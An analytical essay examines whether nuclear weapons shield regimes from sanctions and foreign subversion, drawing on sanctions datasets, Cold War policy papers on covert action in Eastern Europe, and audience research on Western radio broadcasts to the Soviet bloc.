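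The sanctions on India and Pakistan are a poor test of whether nuclear weapons protect a regime, because nobody was trying to remove either government. Comparing them with the sanctions on North Korea shows that the treatment of a nuclear-armed state depends little on its having the weapons. The sanctions on India and Pakistan ended within about three years because the United States wanted to trade with India and fight alongside Pakistan, while North Korea is still under sanctions after twenty years.

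Sanctions can speed up a nuclear programme if the sanctioning country cannot commit to keeping them in place long after the target gets the bomb, according to a formal model in *Nuclear bombs and economic sanctions* (Miyagiwa and Ohno, 2015). If the bomb will eventually bring relief, a government under sanctions has reason to finish it as soon as possible. North Korea's leaders could have concluded from watching India and Pakistan that the bomb would bring relief, but they have not received it so far.

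### Sanctioned regimes without the bomb

| Regime | Main sanctions | Foreign force | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuba | US embargo since the early 1960s, oil cut-off since January 2026 | Failed landing by exiles, 1961 | Still in power |
| Iraq under Saddam Hussein | Near-total UN embargo from 1990 | Invasion, 2003 | Fell within three weeks of the invasion |
| Libya under Gaddafi | US sanctions from the late 1970s, UN sanctions from 1992 | NATO air campaign, 2011 | Fell to rebels with NATO air support |
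| Iran | US sanctions since 1979, UN sanctions in 2006–16 and again since 2025 | Air wars in 2025 and 2026 | Leader killed, regime still in power |
| Venezuela | US oil sanctions from 2019 | US raid, January 2026 | President captured, ruling party still in office |

Sanctions alone did not bring down any of these five regimes. The embargo on Iraq was among the most complete in modern history and cut income per head by more than half, yet Saddam Hussein stayed in power under it for nearly thirteen years. State food rations, which most Iraqi families came to depend on, probably strengthened his control.

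Cuba is the clearest current example of a non-nuclear state under sanctions meant to topple its government. *Cubans struggle with ongoing fuel shortages and blackouts* (Peralta, 2026) reports that the Trump administration has tacitly acknowledged this is the aim of its oil blockade. But an uprising seems less likely than before, because people have less internet access and spend their time getting by. Lillian Guerra, a historian of Cuba whom Peralta interviewed, thinks American policy has made the regime's lesser-known leaders richer and more powerful. President Miguel Díaz-Canel was still in office at the end of November 2026. Traders on the betting site Polymarket put the chance of his leaving by the end of the year at 2.5%, according to *Cuba's Leader Says US Embargo Costs Lives* (The Rio Times, 2026).

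Even force has had mixed results. Israel fought a twelve-day war with Iran in June 2025, and on 28 February 2026 Israel and the United States attacked again and killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. He had no declared heir, and *Who's running Iran now that the supreme leader is dead?* (Edwards, 2026) describes the scramble to replace him. Large protests had peaked the month before the attack, and Trump said the war would pave the way for Iranians to rise up. But according to *Iran war leaves Islamic republic intact and opponents divided* (Al-Monitor, 2026), the war left the exiled opposition more divided and dissidents at home under harsher repression. Azizi (2026) judges in *Tehran Games* that by December Khamenei's son and successor, Mojtaba, was consolidating power.

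American forces captured Venezuelan President Nicolás Maduro in a raid on 3 January 2026. He had stayed in power while the economy shrank by more than 75% between 2013 and 2021, a collapse that began well before the oil sanctions. Seelke writes in *Venezuela's Post-Maduro Political Transition And U.S. Policy* that Maduro's vice president, Delcy Rodríguez, took over with American backing, and that the ruling party is now negotiating with the opposition over elections. The raid changed the country's foreign policy but left most of the regime in place.

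So Kim's and Putin's survival under sanctions is not so unusual that nuclear weapons are needed to explain it. The table's force column shows where nuclear and non-nuclear states differ. Nobody has invaded a nuclear-armed state to remove its regime or sent commandos to seize its president, and the regimes in the table that fell did so after foreign armed forces intervened.

South Africa's white-minority government had nuclear weapons and still gave up power. It secretly built six bombs while under a UN arms embargo and, from the mid-1980s, growing trade and financial sanctions. President F. W. de Klerk ordered the bombs dismantled around 1990 and disclosed them in 1993, and the government lost power in the 1994 election. Sanctions were only one of the pressures on it, alongside revolt at home and the end of the Cold War. Foreign governments suspected that the bombs existed, but the bombs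 were not much of a threat while South Africa wouldn't admit to having them. Still, the case shows that a regime can have nuclear weapons and decide that they are no use against the danger it faces.

### What the large datasets show

The best-known dataset, in *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007), covers 174 cases from 1914 to 2000. The book counts sanctions as a success if the sender achieved at least part of its aim and the sanctions contributed substantially to that result. About a third succeeded by that generous standard. *International Sanctions against Violent Actors* (Peksen, 2022) gives a similar figure of about 30%.

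Hufbauer and colleagues found that sanctions succeeded less often against the kind of regime this question concerns. They succeeded against 28% of autocracies and 47% of democracies. When the aim was regime change or democratisation, the figures were 23% and 78%. Sanctions also worked less often against adversaries (19%) than against friends (46%), who had more trade and goodwill to lose. The effect of regime type is less certain than these percentages suggest, because it was only modest once the researchers accounted for other factors.

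Robert Pape, a political scientist then at Dartmouth, thought even a one-third success rate was far too high. An earlier edition of the dataset had counted 40 successes in 115 cases, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *The Sanctions Dud*. In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, Pape reviewed the 40 and accepted only five, a count also given in the course notes *Sanctions Effectiveness*. He judged that force had settled 18 of the others, that the target had never made the concession in eight, that six were not economic sanctions in the relevant sense, and that three were unclear.

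Kimberly Ann Elliott, one of Hufbauer's co-authors, replied to Pape, who answered with *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*. They disagreed largely about which question to ask. Pape asked whether sanctions can replace force, while Elliott and her colleagues asked whether sanctions contribute to a result, with or without force. Pape's question is more useful for a nuclear-armed target, because force is the tool its enemies are least willing to use.

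The dataset gives some support to the idea that nuclear weapons could make sanctions less effective without deterring states from imposing them. Only nine of the observations involving adversaries were at least partly successful, and seven of those involved military force or the threat of it. If a target's nuclear weapons rule out force, they may remove what made the sanctions work. But the seven observations come from just four conflicts: the two World Wars, the American air strikes on Libya and the no-fly zones over Iraq. Four of the seven come from the Second World War.

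Other researchers have asked whether sanctions shorten rulers' time in office, whatever the sanctions' stated aim. Nikolay Marinov found in 2005 that they raise a leader's yearly risk of losing office by roughly a quarter. Most leaders in such data lose office by ordinary means such as elections, so this does not show that sanctions bring down regimes. In 2010 Abel Escribà-Folch and Joseph Wright looked only at dictatorships. They found that sanctions made personal dictators, who depend on foreign money to reward their followers, more likely to lose power. Sanctions had little effect on single-party and military regimes, which collected more taxes and spent more on repression and favours. On these findings, China, as a single-party state, would be a hard target for sanctions with or without nuclear weapons.

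There seems to be no published study that tests whether a target's nuclear weapons make sanctions less likely to succeed or to bring down its regime. Such a study would be difficult to do well because so few autocracies have had nuclear weapons. If sanctions meant to topple an autocracy succeed 23% of the time, and nuclear weapons make no difference, three attempts against nuclear-armed autocracies would all fail by chance about 46% of the time (0.77³). It would take twelve failures in a row to bring that probability below 5%, and there have not been that many.

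Nuclear-armed states also differ from other targets in ways that would make sanctions fail even without the weapons. Russia and China are very large, and North Korea has China as a patron. In Hufbauer and colleagues' data, sanctions cases lasted more than 13 years on average when another major power helped the target, compared with less than six when none did.

The largest problem with comparing nuclear and non-nuclear states may be that they already differed before any of them got the bomb. *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* argues that countries that depend heavily on the United States avoid starting weapons programmes because they fear sanctions, so only insulated, inward-looking regimes have gone ahead since the late 1970s. Hufbauer's essay cites South Korea and Taiwan, which gave up their nuclear ambitions in the 1970s after only a threat of sanctions. If this is right,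 the regimes that end up with both the bomb and sanctions were already the best able to endure sanctions, and a simple comparison would wrongly attribute their resilience to the weapons.

### Is the bomb insurance for rulers?

North Korea has argued for years that nuclear weapons protect regimes from being overthrown. In March 2011, as NATO bombed Libya, North Korea's foreign ministry called Gaddafi's earlier nuclear disarmament a trick to disarm the country before invading it. After North Korea's fourth nuclear test, in January 2016, its state news agency said that Saddam Hussein and Gaddafi fell because they gave up their nuclear programmes. Kim Jong Un made much the same argument when he praised nuclear weapons after the attack on Iran.

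North Korea's account of Libya serves its own interests and simplifies the history. In 2003 Gaddafi gave up equipment for a nuclear weapons program that might never have produced a bomb. In return he got years of better relations and an end to most sanctions. His own citizens started the revolt of 2011, and nuclear weapons could not have stopped them. But North Korea's account is hard to dismiss on the narrower question of NATO's intervention. Nuclear weapons would probably have kept NATO's aircraft away, and Gaddafi's army was closing in on the rebels' main city when the bombing began.

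D'Ambruoso (2023), in *The restraining effect of nuclear deterrence*, argues that even North Korea's small arsenal has deterred the United States. But North Korea was difficult to attack before it had nuclear weapons. In June 1994 the Clinton administration considered bombing the country's main nuclear site but held back, partly because North Korean artillery could have killed huge numbers of people in and around Seoul. Nuclear weapons probably made an attack even less likely, but they added to a conventional deterrent that Libya and Iraq never had.

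Getting the bomb can also endanger a ruler, because the sanctions it brings can raise the risk of a coup or revolt. Suppose a ruler without the bomb faces a 1% risk each year of removal by a foreign attack and a 3% risk of removal by a coup or revolt. Getting the bomb eliminates the first risk, but sanctions raise the second by a quarter, to 3.75%. The total falls from 4% to 3.75%, so the ruler is slightly safer. If the risk of attack was only 0.5% to begin with, the total rises from 3.5% to 3.75%, and the bomb makes the ruler less safe. These numbers are invented, except for the quarter, which is Marinov's estimate for leaders in general. This trade-off may help to explain why North Korea accepted sanctions to get the bomb while most dictators have never tried to build one.

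The years before the bomb is ready can be the most dangerous for a regime. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Iran's nuclear programme was a main reason for the attacks of 2025 and 2026. A ruler who starts a programme faces sanctions and a higher risk of attack, and gains any protection only if the programme is finished.

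## Did Soviet nuclear weapons restrain Western covert action?

The dangerous period for the Soviet Union ran from 1945, when the United States first used nuclear weapons, to August 1949, when the Soviet Union first tested its own. American officials began planning a covert campaign against communist rule in Eastern Europe before that period ended, and continued the campaign for years afterwards. If Soviet weapons restrained the campaign, the officials should have become more cautious as the Soviet arsenal grew, and should have given that as a reason in their papers, many of which are now public.

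### What the policy papers allowed

In June 1948 the National Security Council, the president's committee for foreign and military policy, issued directive NSC 10/2. It allowed propaganda, economic warfare, sabotage and help for guerrillas and underground resistance movements, as long as the government could plausibly deny its role. It ruled out open fighting by regular armed forces. *George Kennan and the Inauguration of Political Warfare* summarises the traditional account, in which officials were reacting to the communist takeover of Czechoslovakia, a war scare that March and the Soviet blockade of West Berlin.

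That November the National Security Council's *U.S. Objectives With Respect to the USSR To Counter Soviet Threats* (1948), or NSC 20/4, set the aim of putting "the maximum strain on the Soviet structure of power" by methods short of war. The main target was Moscow's relationship with its communist satellites in Eastern Europe. The council already worried that war could break out if either side misjudged how far it could push the other. The main reason for caution in 1948 was the Soviet army, which the council estimated could overrun continental Europe in about six months. It estimated that serious atomic attacks on the United States might not be possible until 1955.

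The next major paper, the National Security Council's *United States Policy Toward the Soviet Satellite States in Eastern Europe* (NSC 58/2), began as a draft dated 25 August 1949, four days before the first Soviet nuclear test. NSC 58/2 recommended encouraging communist leaders in the satellites to break with Moscow, as Josip Broz Tito of Yugoslavia had done in 1948. It warned that trying to install democratic governments immediately might provoke a war, and it called for officials to weigh each operation against the likely retaliation.

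This limited the scale of covert action, but nothing in the published text connects the limit with the Soviet bomb. The first Soviet bomb clearly did not deter the attempt. When the council adopted the final version in December, eleven weeks after President Truman announced the Soviet test, it still thought the time was ripe to go on the offensive.

By December 1953 Stalin was dead and the Soviet Union had tested a bomb that used some fusion fuel. The National Security Council's *United States Policy Toward The Soviet Satellites In Eastern Europe* (1953), or NSC 174, called for more covert activity to undermine the satellite regimes, but warned against inciting a "premature revolt". It said that armed support for revolutionary movements would in all probability start a global war, except possibly in Albania, which had no land border with the rest of the Soviet bloc. It also said that America's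 allies were expected to give little support to such a war.

In any case, they doubted that anything short of war would work. They counted 538,000 Soviet soldiers and 24,000 security troops in the satellites and the Soviet zone of Austria, and saw no way for a major satellite to break free without a war or Moscow's consent.

Minutes of the National Security Council (1953) show that Harold Stassen, who ran the foreign aid agency, raised one concern about the paper, asking whether anyone had planned for a revolt that succeeded. Allen Dulles, the head of the CIA, and C. D. Jackson, an adviser to President Eisenhower on psychological warfare, answered that they were making plans.

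Soviet nuclear weapons became an explicit reason for caution in 1954. In August the National Security Council's *Guidelines Under NSC 162/2 for FY 1956* (1954) put the explosive power of the Soviet stockpile at 25 megatons, or 25 million tons of TNT. A year earlier, analysts had estimated 6 megatons and had not expected 25 until 1957. They now forecast at least 172 megatons by 1959. Officials concluded that total war would soon threaten both sides' survival. This threat could produce "mutual deterrence", in which each side would avoid actions that it thought materially increased the risk of general war.

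The National Security Council's *Basic National Security Policy* (1954), or NSC 5440, a draft from that December, repeats the forecast of mutual deterrence. It keeps covert action as a tool but aims mainly to change how communist governments behave. It ranks the security of the regime and the country as the first Soviet aim and the hold on the satellites as the second, with expansion further down. The drafters thought that even the risk of general war would probably not stop Moscow from hitting back at what it saw as an imminent threat. In other words, they believed that Soviet leaders were more resolved over Eastern Europe than the United States was.

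### Landings and airdrops

The operations were small and mostly disastrous. In October 1949 British intelligence began landing Albanian exiles on Albania's coast, and in November 1950 the CIA began dropping others by parachute. The Albanian security police killed or captured many of them and forced captured radio operators to keep sending messages, which drew more agents into traps. In 1954 the regime publicly tried some of the survivors.

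The CIA dropped its first agents into Ukraine in September 1949 to contact nationalist guerrillas who had been fighting Soviet rule since the Second World War. Soviet forces had already worn the guerrillas down with informers and mass deportations, and in March 1950 they killed the guerrillas' commander. An internal CIA history later called the agency's effort ill-fated and tragic.

British intelligence used fast boats with German crews to land agents in Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania. Soviet officers had set up false resistance groups to receive them, and some agents lived in the forest for months with men who worked for Soviet intelligence. The Polish security police similarly ran a fake version of an underground organisation called WiN, collected the CIA's money, and revealed the deception on the radio in December 1952.

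Kim Philby, a British intelligence officer and Soviet spy who helped coordinate the Albanian operation from Washington, probably betrayed some of the early missions, and he is the best-known explanation for its failure. But he left Washington in June 1951, and the Albanian police caught some of their most important prisoners more than two years later. Exile groups were also full of gossip and informers. Betrayal made the agents' position worse, but they would have faced a very effective police force even without it.

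Historians disagree about whether these operations were attempts to roll back Soviet power, which is the usual view. According to research in declassified CIA and British files, the Western services did not seek regime change in Albania, where they concentrated on intelligence and propaganda, or in Ukraine, where they mostly wanted early warning of a Soviet invasion of Western Europe.

The files include a CIA memorandum from December 1952 about planning for an uprising in Albania, so some officers evidently kept the possibility open, but governments plan for many things they never attempt. If the aims were modest, the operations failed less completely than their reputation suggests, and there was less of an American retreat for nuclear weapons to explain.

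### How often did covert regime change work?

The political scientist Lindsey O'Rourke has compiled the fullest list of American attempts to overthrow foreign governments during the Cold War. Her book *Covert Regime Change* (2018) lists 64 covert attempts and six open ones between 1947 and 1989. The covert methods were assassination, sponsoring coups, manipulating elections and secretly helping dissidents to oust a government. The forces that the United States backed took power in 25 of the 64 covert cases (39%), which O'Rourke counts as successes.

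O'Rourke sorts the attempts by motive. Offensive operations aimed to overthrow a military rival or break up its alliance. Preventive operations aimed to stop a government from becoming a threat, for instance by joining the other side. Hegemonic operations, mostly in Latin America, aimed to keep a weaker neighbour subordinate. Only three of the 23 offensive operations succeeded, compared with 22 of the other 41.

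Thirteen of the offensive operations began in 1949 against the Soviet Union and its European satellites, and all of them failed. These failures are weaker evidence than they seem that a nuclear-armed bloc is hard to subvert, because O'Rourke lists each territory separately. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania count as three failures, although the same services ran similar operations in all three and lost to the same police. Without the thirteen, the overall success rate would be 49%.

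Communist regimes without nuclear weapons also survived. In O'Rourke's data, the United States tried to overthrow the governments of North Korea, North Vietnam and Cuba between 1950 and 1968, and failed each time. China's government survived American covert action that began in 1949, fifteen years before China's first nuclear test. Soviet or Chinese support may have deterred stronger action against these regimes, but their shared features, large police forces and ruling parties that controlled the army, explain the failures better than nuclear weapons do.

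According to *Roundtable 13-3* (Rovner, Grauer and colleagues, 2021), a set of reviews of O'Rourke's book, O'Rourke accepts that American officials may not have sought regime change in Eastern Europe and may only have wanted to make dominating the region more burdensome for Moscow. By that measure, a guerrilla band that tied down Soviet troops for two years was of some use to the United States, even though the guerrillas themselves did not benefit.

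Jon Lindsay, one of the reviewers, argues that a government often chooses covert action because it doesn't care enough about the outcome to send an army. The target cares a great deal, since it is fighting for its survival, and it can take comfort from its enemy's restraint. The same reasoning applies to targets without nuclear weapons.

### Did the bomb cause the retreat?

The historian Gregory Mitrovich has made the strongest case that Soviet nuclear weapons restrained Western covert action. In *Undermining the Kremlin* (2000), he argues that senior American officials set out after 1947 to destabilise the Soviet system itself, by provoking conflict among its leaders and unrest in Eastern Europe. In his account, they gave up only when Soviet atomic and then thermonuclear weapons made the strategy too dangerous.

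The timing of the policy papers partly supports Mitrovich. In December 1953 the council wanted to undermine the satellite regimes. A year later, when American estimates of the Soviet stockpile had roughly quadrupled, the drafters of NSC 5440 put more emphasis on persuading communist governments to change their policies. In the same draft, the State Department proposed giving up some "actions regarded as provocative", partly because Soviet leaders who expected an attack might decide to strike first. Other agencies had not yet agreed to this wording.

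But NSC 174 dealt only with the satellites and NSC 5440 with American strategy as a whole, so some of the difference in tone is unsurprising. NSC 174 also remained in force. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on preparations for the Geneva summit of July 1955 quotes a policy in which NSC 174 is still current and the ultimate goal is still to end Soviet control over the satellites.

The rules on covert action did not become much stricter either. National Security Council directive NSC 5412/2 of December 1955 still allowed sabotage, subversion of hostile states and help for guerrillas and underground resistance. Eisenhower did tighten supervision. The State Department's *U.S. Covert Actions and Counter-Insurgency Programs* describes the CIA as near the peak of its independence when Truman left office, and dates the first limits to 1954. Fear of nuclear war could well explain the tighter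 supervision, but so could the episode of the fake WiN.

American officials also expected covert action to fail, which was reason enough to stop even without a nuclear threat. Soviet troops could crush any revolt, and the police had caught most of the agents. NSC 174, a paper by the council's staff, warned that rushing to build up resistance networks could destroy them, because the security services had become so good at finding them. A year later, NSC 5440 predicted that American action was unlikely to seriously weaken Moscow's hold on the satellites.

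Allied reluctance is harder to separate from Soviet nuclear weapons. In August 1954 the National Security Council observed that the allies were growing more cautious about anything that might raise the risk of war. NSC 5440 partly attributes the strains in the alliance to the allies' growing fear of atomic war. Britain and West Germany were within range of Soviet bombers years before most of the United States was. Soviet nuclear weapons may therefore have restrained Washington indirectly, by frightening the governments whose territory and help it needed.

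Albania offers a partial test, because it had no large Soviet garrison and Soviet troops could not easily reach it. NSC 174 describes it as probably the best place for covert action, because the risk of Soviet military intervention was lower there. The National Security Council's staff still wanted a careful estimate of how Moscow might retaliate elsewhere, so they may have had nuclear weapons in mind. They also worried that Greece, Italy and Yugoslavia would quarrel over Albanian territory. The covert operation in Albania failed anyway. The regime was small and isolated and had no nuclear weapons, but its police were better than the agents. By the end of the 1950s, the guidance in the State Department's *Vol. X, Part 1, FRUS, 1958-60* was to increase contacts with Albania and eventually let American tourists visit.

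Secrecy also limited the scale of covert action, since a government that has to hide its role cannot send tanks. Austin Carson's *Secret Wars*, reviewed alongside O'Rourke's book in *Covert Wars, To What End?* (Preble 2019), argues that rivals often know about each other's secret operations but keep quiet so that angry publics don't force them into a larger war. In Korea, Stalin sent Soviet pilots to fight the Americans with orders to use only memorised Chinese words on the radio, but the pilots forgot the words in their first real fight. Fear of nuclear war was a good reason for such pretence, but Germany, Italy and the Soviet Union had also concealed their roles in the Spanish Civil War, before nuclear weapons existed.

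Growing Soviet nuclear strength probably discouraged Americans from expanding a campaign that was already failing. It is much less likely that they would have continued it if Soviet nuclear strength had not grown, because the troops and police would still have been there.

### East Germany in 1953 and Hungary in 1956

Two revolts tested how far Western governments would go when the people of a Soviet satellite rose against its regime. On 17 June 1953 strikes and protests spread to hundreds of East German towns, and Soviet tanks put them down. Eisenhower told the National Security Council that the unrest would have to become more serious and widespread before the United States sent arms. American officials instead handed out more than five million food parcels to East Germans who came to West Berlin. They also approved a plan to encourage resistance in the satellites "short of mass rebellion".

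The Soviet Union had only about 120 nuclear weapons at the time and few ways to deliver them to America, while the United States had more than a thousand. Western Europe was much easier to hit, but Britain's prime minister, Winston Churchill, had other reasons to stay out. He wanted a summit with Stalin's successors and thought their army had acted with restraint. The most obvious obstacle was that Soviet troops already occupied East Germany, so armed help would have meant attacking them.

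The Hungarian revolt of October 1956 was far more serious. For a few days the rebels seemed to have won, and a new government announced that Hungary would leave the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet military alliance. Soviet forces returned in strength on 4 November and killed about 2,500 Hungarians. Some Hungarians had taken Radio Free Europe's broadcasts as a promise of help, but the CIA had told its officers in Vienna not to send American weapons, and it had very few people in Hungary who could have used them.

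Eisenhower's private remarks are the best evidence that Soviet nuclear weapons mattered. On 26 October he asked the council whether Soviet leaders who were losing their satellites might take extreme measures and even start a global war. He compared them with Hitler, who had fought on in 1945 knowing he was beaten. The next day his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, said in a speech that the United States did not see the satellites as potential military allies, and American diplomats made sure Moscow had noticed.

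The American decision not to intervene in Hungary in 1956 is very close to what we would expect if nuclear weapons protected a regime by making its opponents afraid of its desperation. The United States had about eight times as many nuclear weapons as the Soviet Union, yet President Eisenhower worried about making Soviet leaders desperate. But there were also strong conventional reasons to stay out, and a president with no fear of Soviet bombs might easily have made the same decision. Hungary had no coast, and an army sent to help it would have had to cross neutral Austria or a communist country and then fight the Soviet army. Britain and France were busy attacking Egypt over the Suez Canal.

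The revolt may have taught Eastern Europeans that no Western army would come to help them. If so, that lesson gave the remaining regimes some protection. Soviet nuclear weapons were partly responsible, but only to the extent that they kept the West from intervening.

### Poland in the 1980s

Western covert action revived in the 1980s, when it should have almost disappeared if the size of the Soviet arsenal had been what restrained the West. The table compares the two arsenals with what Western governments did. Outside researchers estimated the Soviet numbers.

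| Year | Soviet warheads | American warheads | Western action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1949 | 1 | About 170 | Landed agents in Albania, Ukraine and the Baltic states |
| 1953 | About 120 | About 1,200 | Gave food to East Germans, sent no arms |
| 1956 | About 430 | About 3,700 | Sent no arms to Hungary |
| 1983 | About 35,000 | About 23,000 | Funded Poland's opposition, armed Afghan rebels |

Solidarity, an independent Polish trade union founded in 1980, grew to about ten million members. Poland's communist government imposed martial law in December 1981, jailed Solidarity's leaders and later banned the union. In November 1982 President Reagan authorised the CIA to help what was left of it. The agency spent less than $20 million over the rest of the decade, mostly on printing equipment, radio transmitters and other ways of reaching the public. It sent the money through intermediaries, so many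 of the Poles who used it did not know its source. American trade unions gave their own support more openly.

The CIA sent Solidarity no weapons. Fear of a Soviet invasion may have been one reason, since Soviet nuclear weapons would have ruled out a Western military response to an invasion. But the limit on American aid also suited Solidarity, which had chosen non-violence and did not want arms. Proof of CIA support would also have confirmed the government's propaganda about the movement.

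Washington was willing to go further in Afghanistan. According to Preble, officials at first kept aid to the Afghan rebels small because they feared that the Soviet Union would attack Pakistan, through which the aid passed. In March 1985 Reagan approved more sophisticated weapons and the new aim of forcing the Soviet army out. American officials had changed their estimate of how much pressure Moscow would tolerate, although Soviet nuclear forces had not shrunk.

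Solidarity won a partly free election in June 1989 and led a new government that September. O'Rourke counts this as one of only three offensive successes, along with Afghanistan and Nicaragua. She counts an operation as a success if the American-backed side took power, so her count does not show that CIA money caused the victory. Solidarity had millions of supporters and the help of the Catholic Church before the CIA became involved. By 1989 it also no longer had to fear Soviet troops, the largest obstacle to every earlier revolt.

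Reagan's wider policy was more ambitious than Eisenhower's, at least on paper. In January 1983 Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 75 (NSDD-75), which set three tasks for American policy towards the Soviet Union: to contain and gradually reverse Soviet expansion, to promote change inside the country, and to negotiate. The directive called for change towards a more pluralist system in which the ruling elite had less power, but only "within the narrow limits available to us".

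NSDD-75 made the nature of the Soviet regime an open concern of American policy at a time when Moscow could have destroyed the United States many times over. Soviet weapons plainly did not deter that, but it is harder to say whether they kept the goal modest. NSDD-75 sought gradual change and did not propose to overthrow the Soviet government. That restraint would fit a fear of nuclear war, but it would also fit the experience of the 1950s, when more aggressive methods mostly got the people who tried them killed.

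### The war scare of 1983

The pressure of the early 1980s included at least one frightening moment. From 1981 the KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, ordered its officers abroad to look for signs that the West was preparing a surprise nuclear attack. In 1983 Reagan called the Soviet Union an evil empire and announced plans for a missile defence system, and NATO prepared to station new American missiles in West Germany that could reach Soviet territory within minutes. In September a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner, killing all 269 people on board. Later that month a Soviet warning system falsely reported incoming American missiles.

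In November NATO held Able Archer 83, an annual exercise in which officers practised the procedures for launching nuclear weapons. Soviet commanders put some aircraft in East Germany and Poland on alert, and crews reportedly loaded nuclear bombs. Leonard Perroots, an American air force intelligence officer in Germany, noticed unusual activity but advised against raising the Western alert level.

Historians disagree about how close this came to war. Much of the early evidence came from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer secretly working for Britain. He knew what the KGB was asking its London officers to look for, but not necessarily what the leaders in Moscow believed. American intelligence analysts concluded in 1984 that the Soviet leaders had not really expected an attack. A presidential advisory board reviewed the evidence in 1990 and thought that the analysts had been far too confident, and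 that the United States might have put relations on a hair trigger without realising it.

The historian Simon Miles reached the opposite conclusion in a 2020 article, *The War Scare That Wasn't*. In records from Moscow's Eastern European allies, he found little sign that Soviet leaders thought Able Archer was cover for a real attack. Nate Jones, who spent years getting American records of the exercise declassified, takes the danger more seriously. The most important Soviet files remain closed. Soviet leaders probably worried about a surprise attack in general, but it is much less certain that they feared one during the exercise.

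Whatever danger there was came mainly from missiles, military exercises and warning systems. There is little sign that anyone in Moscow considered nuclear action over printing equipment in Poland. Schelling's idea of accidental war would predict this pattern.

The scare affected Reagan, who was surprised to learn that Soviet officials might sincerely fear an American attack. In January 1984 he gave a much more conciliatory speech and called for talks. But this softening did not extend to covert action. The CIA continued to fund Solidarity, and a little over a year later Reagan expanded aid to the Afghan rebels.

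## What did Western broadcasting to the Soviet bloc achieve?

The CIA's landings and airdrops in Eastern Europe failed within a few years, but its largest operation there, the Munich radio stations Radio Free Europe and Radio Liberty, ran for two decades. The US government refused to admit that it sponsored them. Kyiv Post's *Soviet Cold War Operations against RFE/RL Ukrainian Service* quotes a secret 1969 CIA report that called them the "oldest, largest, most costly, and probably most successful" covert projects aimed at the region. By then they had cost over $300 million, more than fifteen times what the agency later spent on Solidarity.

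### How the stations worked

Radio Free Europe began broadcasting in 1950, mainly to Poland, Czechoslovakia, Hungary, Romania and Bulgaria. Radio Liberty followed in March 1953, in Russian and other languages of the Soviet Union. Both tried to sound like the domestic station listeners would have had without censorship, so they concentrated on news about the listeners' own country. Voice of America, the US government's official station, offered more entertainment and more news about America. The British government paid for the BBC's foreign-language services but left editorial decisions to the BBC.

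The plan for the Munich stations grew out of Kennan's proposals of spring 1948. Estudos sobre o Comunismo's *CWIHP* (2012), a list of declassified papers, describes a meeting that August at which officials from the CIA and the State and Defense Departments discussed setting up a philanthropic organisation to sponsor émigré broadcasts. The resulting committee appealed to the American public for donations, which helped to hide that most of the money came from the CIA.

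Émigrés wrote and read most of the programmes. They knew the language and the local jokes, and they had strong feelings about the governments that had driven them out. American managers issued policy guidance but could not check every script before it went on air. By 1957 Radio Free Europe also regularly monitored 35 Soviet-bloc stations and transcribed up to 50,000 words a day, according to *To Monitor and Be Monitored*.

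In January 1971, Senator Clifford Case revealed the CIA's role, and Congress began to fund the stations openly. J. William Fulbright, who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, attacked them as relics of the Cold War. The Heritage Foundation's *Mobilizing the Airwaves* says a presidential commission defended them in 1973, arguing that they had an indirect but appreciable long-term effect.

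### Jamming

Jamming a foreign station means broadcasting noise on its frequency. Popular Electronics (1959), an American magazine, reported more than 2,500 jamming stations in the Soviet bloc against 85 Voice of America transmitters. R. Eugene Parta, who ran the Munich stations' research on Soviet listeners, wrote in *Trends in Listening to Western Broadcasters in the USSR* (2007) that jamming cost Moscow considerably more than the broadcasts cost the West. AIB (2020), a broadcasters' association, more cautiously calls this a theory.

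Jamming had gaps. Local jammers covered a city but not the countryside around it, so some people took their radios to country cottages. Long-range jammers bounced their signals off a layer of the upper atmosphere that weakens after dark, so at dusk the signals from jammers far to the east faded while broadcasts from Western Europe still got through.

The table gives Parta's estimates of the share of Soviet adults whom each station reached in an average week.

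| Station | Weekly reach in the 1980s | Periods of Soviet jamming |
|---|---|---|
| Voice of America | About 15% | 1948–63, 1968–73, 1980–87 |
| BBC | 5–10% | 1948–63, 1968–73, 1980–87 |
| Radio Liberty | About 7% in 1980, 10% in 1988, 16.8% in late 1989 | 1953–88 |
| Deutsche Welle (West Germany) | About 5%, falling to 2% by 1990 | 1962–63, 1968–73, 1980–87 |

Radio Liberty's audience jumped as soon as jamming stopped in November 1988, which suggests jamming had worked fairly well against the station. But most of its new listeners came from other Western stations, and the total audience for Western stations grew only slightly. Jamming seems to have had more effect on how often people listened than on how many did. In a survey from the early 1980s, 51% of listeners said they tuned in less often than before August 1980, when Moscow resumed jamming the other stations. The average listener tuned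 in about 2.2 times a week in 1980 and 3.4 times in 1989.

### How many people listened?

Western researchers could not run surveys inside the Soviet Union, so they interviewed Soviet citizens travelling abroad. Parta (2007), in *Measuring the Audience to Western Broadcasters in the USSR*, describes more than 50,000 such interviews between 1972 and 1990. Travellers were more likely than other Soviet citizens to be male, urban, educated and members of the Communist Party. Researchers corrected for this with a computer model from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which in essence estimated how often each kind of person listened and weighted each kind by its share of the Soviet population.

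Suppose 80% of travellers are educated, and 40% of educated travellers listen, compared with 10% of the others. The raw average is then 34%. If only 40% of the whole population is educated, the corrected estimate is 22%.

No such correction was possible for loyalty. Soviet authorities screened travellers politically before letting them go, and loyal citizens might have listened less or been afraid to admit listening. But people who got to travel may have been unusually curious about the outside world.

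The corrected estimates put the weekly audience for Western stations at about a quarter of Soviet adults between 1978 and 1990. In 1989, more than 50 million people listened each week and about 25 million on an average day (Parta 2007). Party members listened about as often as everyone else, so the broadcasts reached people inside the regime as well as its opponents.

Soviet sociologists had secretly studied the same audience. *Comparison of SAAOR Findings with Data from the Archives of the Institute* (Parta, 2007) compares the traveller estimates with a Soviet study of 6,365 people in six large cities around 1980. The Soviet researchers found that 27% listened weekly, while the traveller estimates for 1979–81 ranged from 20% to 25.7%.

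The Soviet figure covers only cities, while the traveller figures cover the whole country, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. City people listened much more than villagers, so the urban figure should have been clearly higher. Either the traveller method overestimated the national audience, or some city residents hid their listening from Soviet interviewers. Still, both sources point to tens of millions of listeners.

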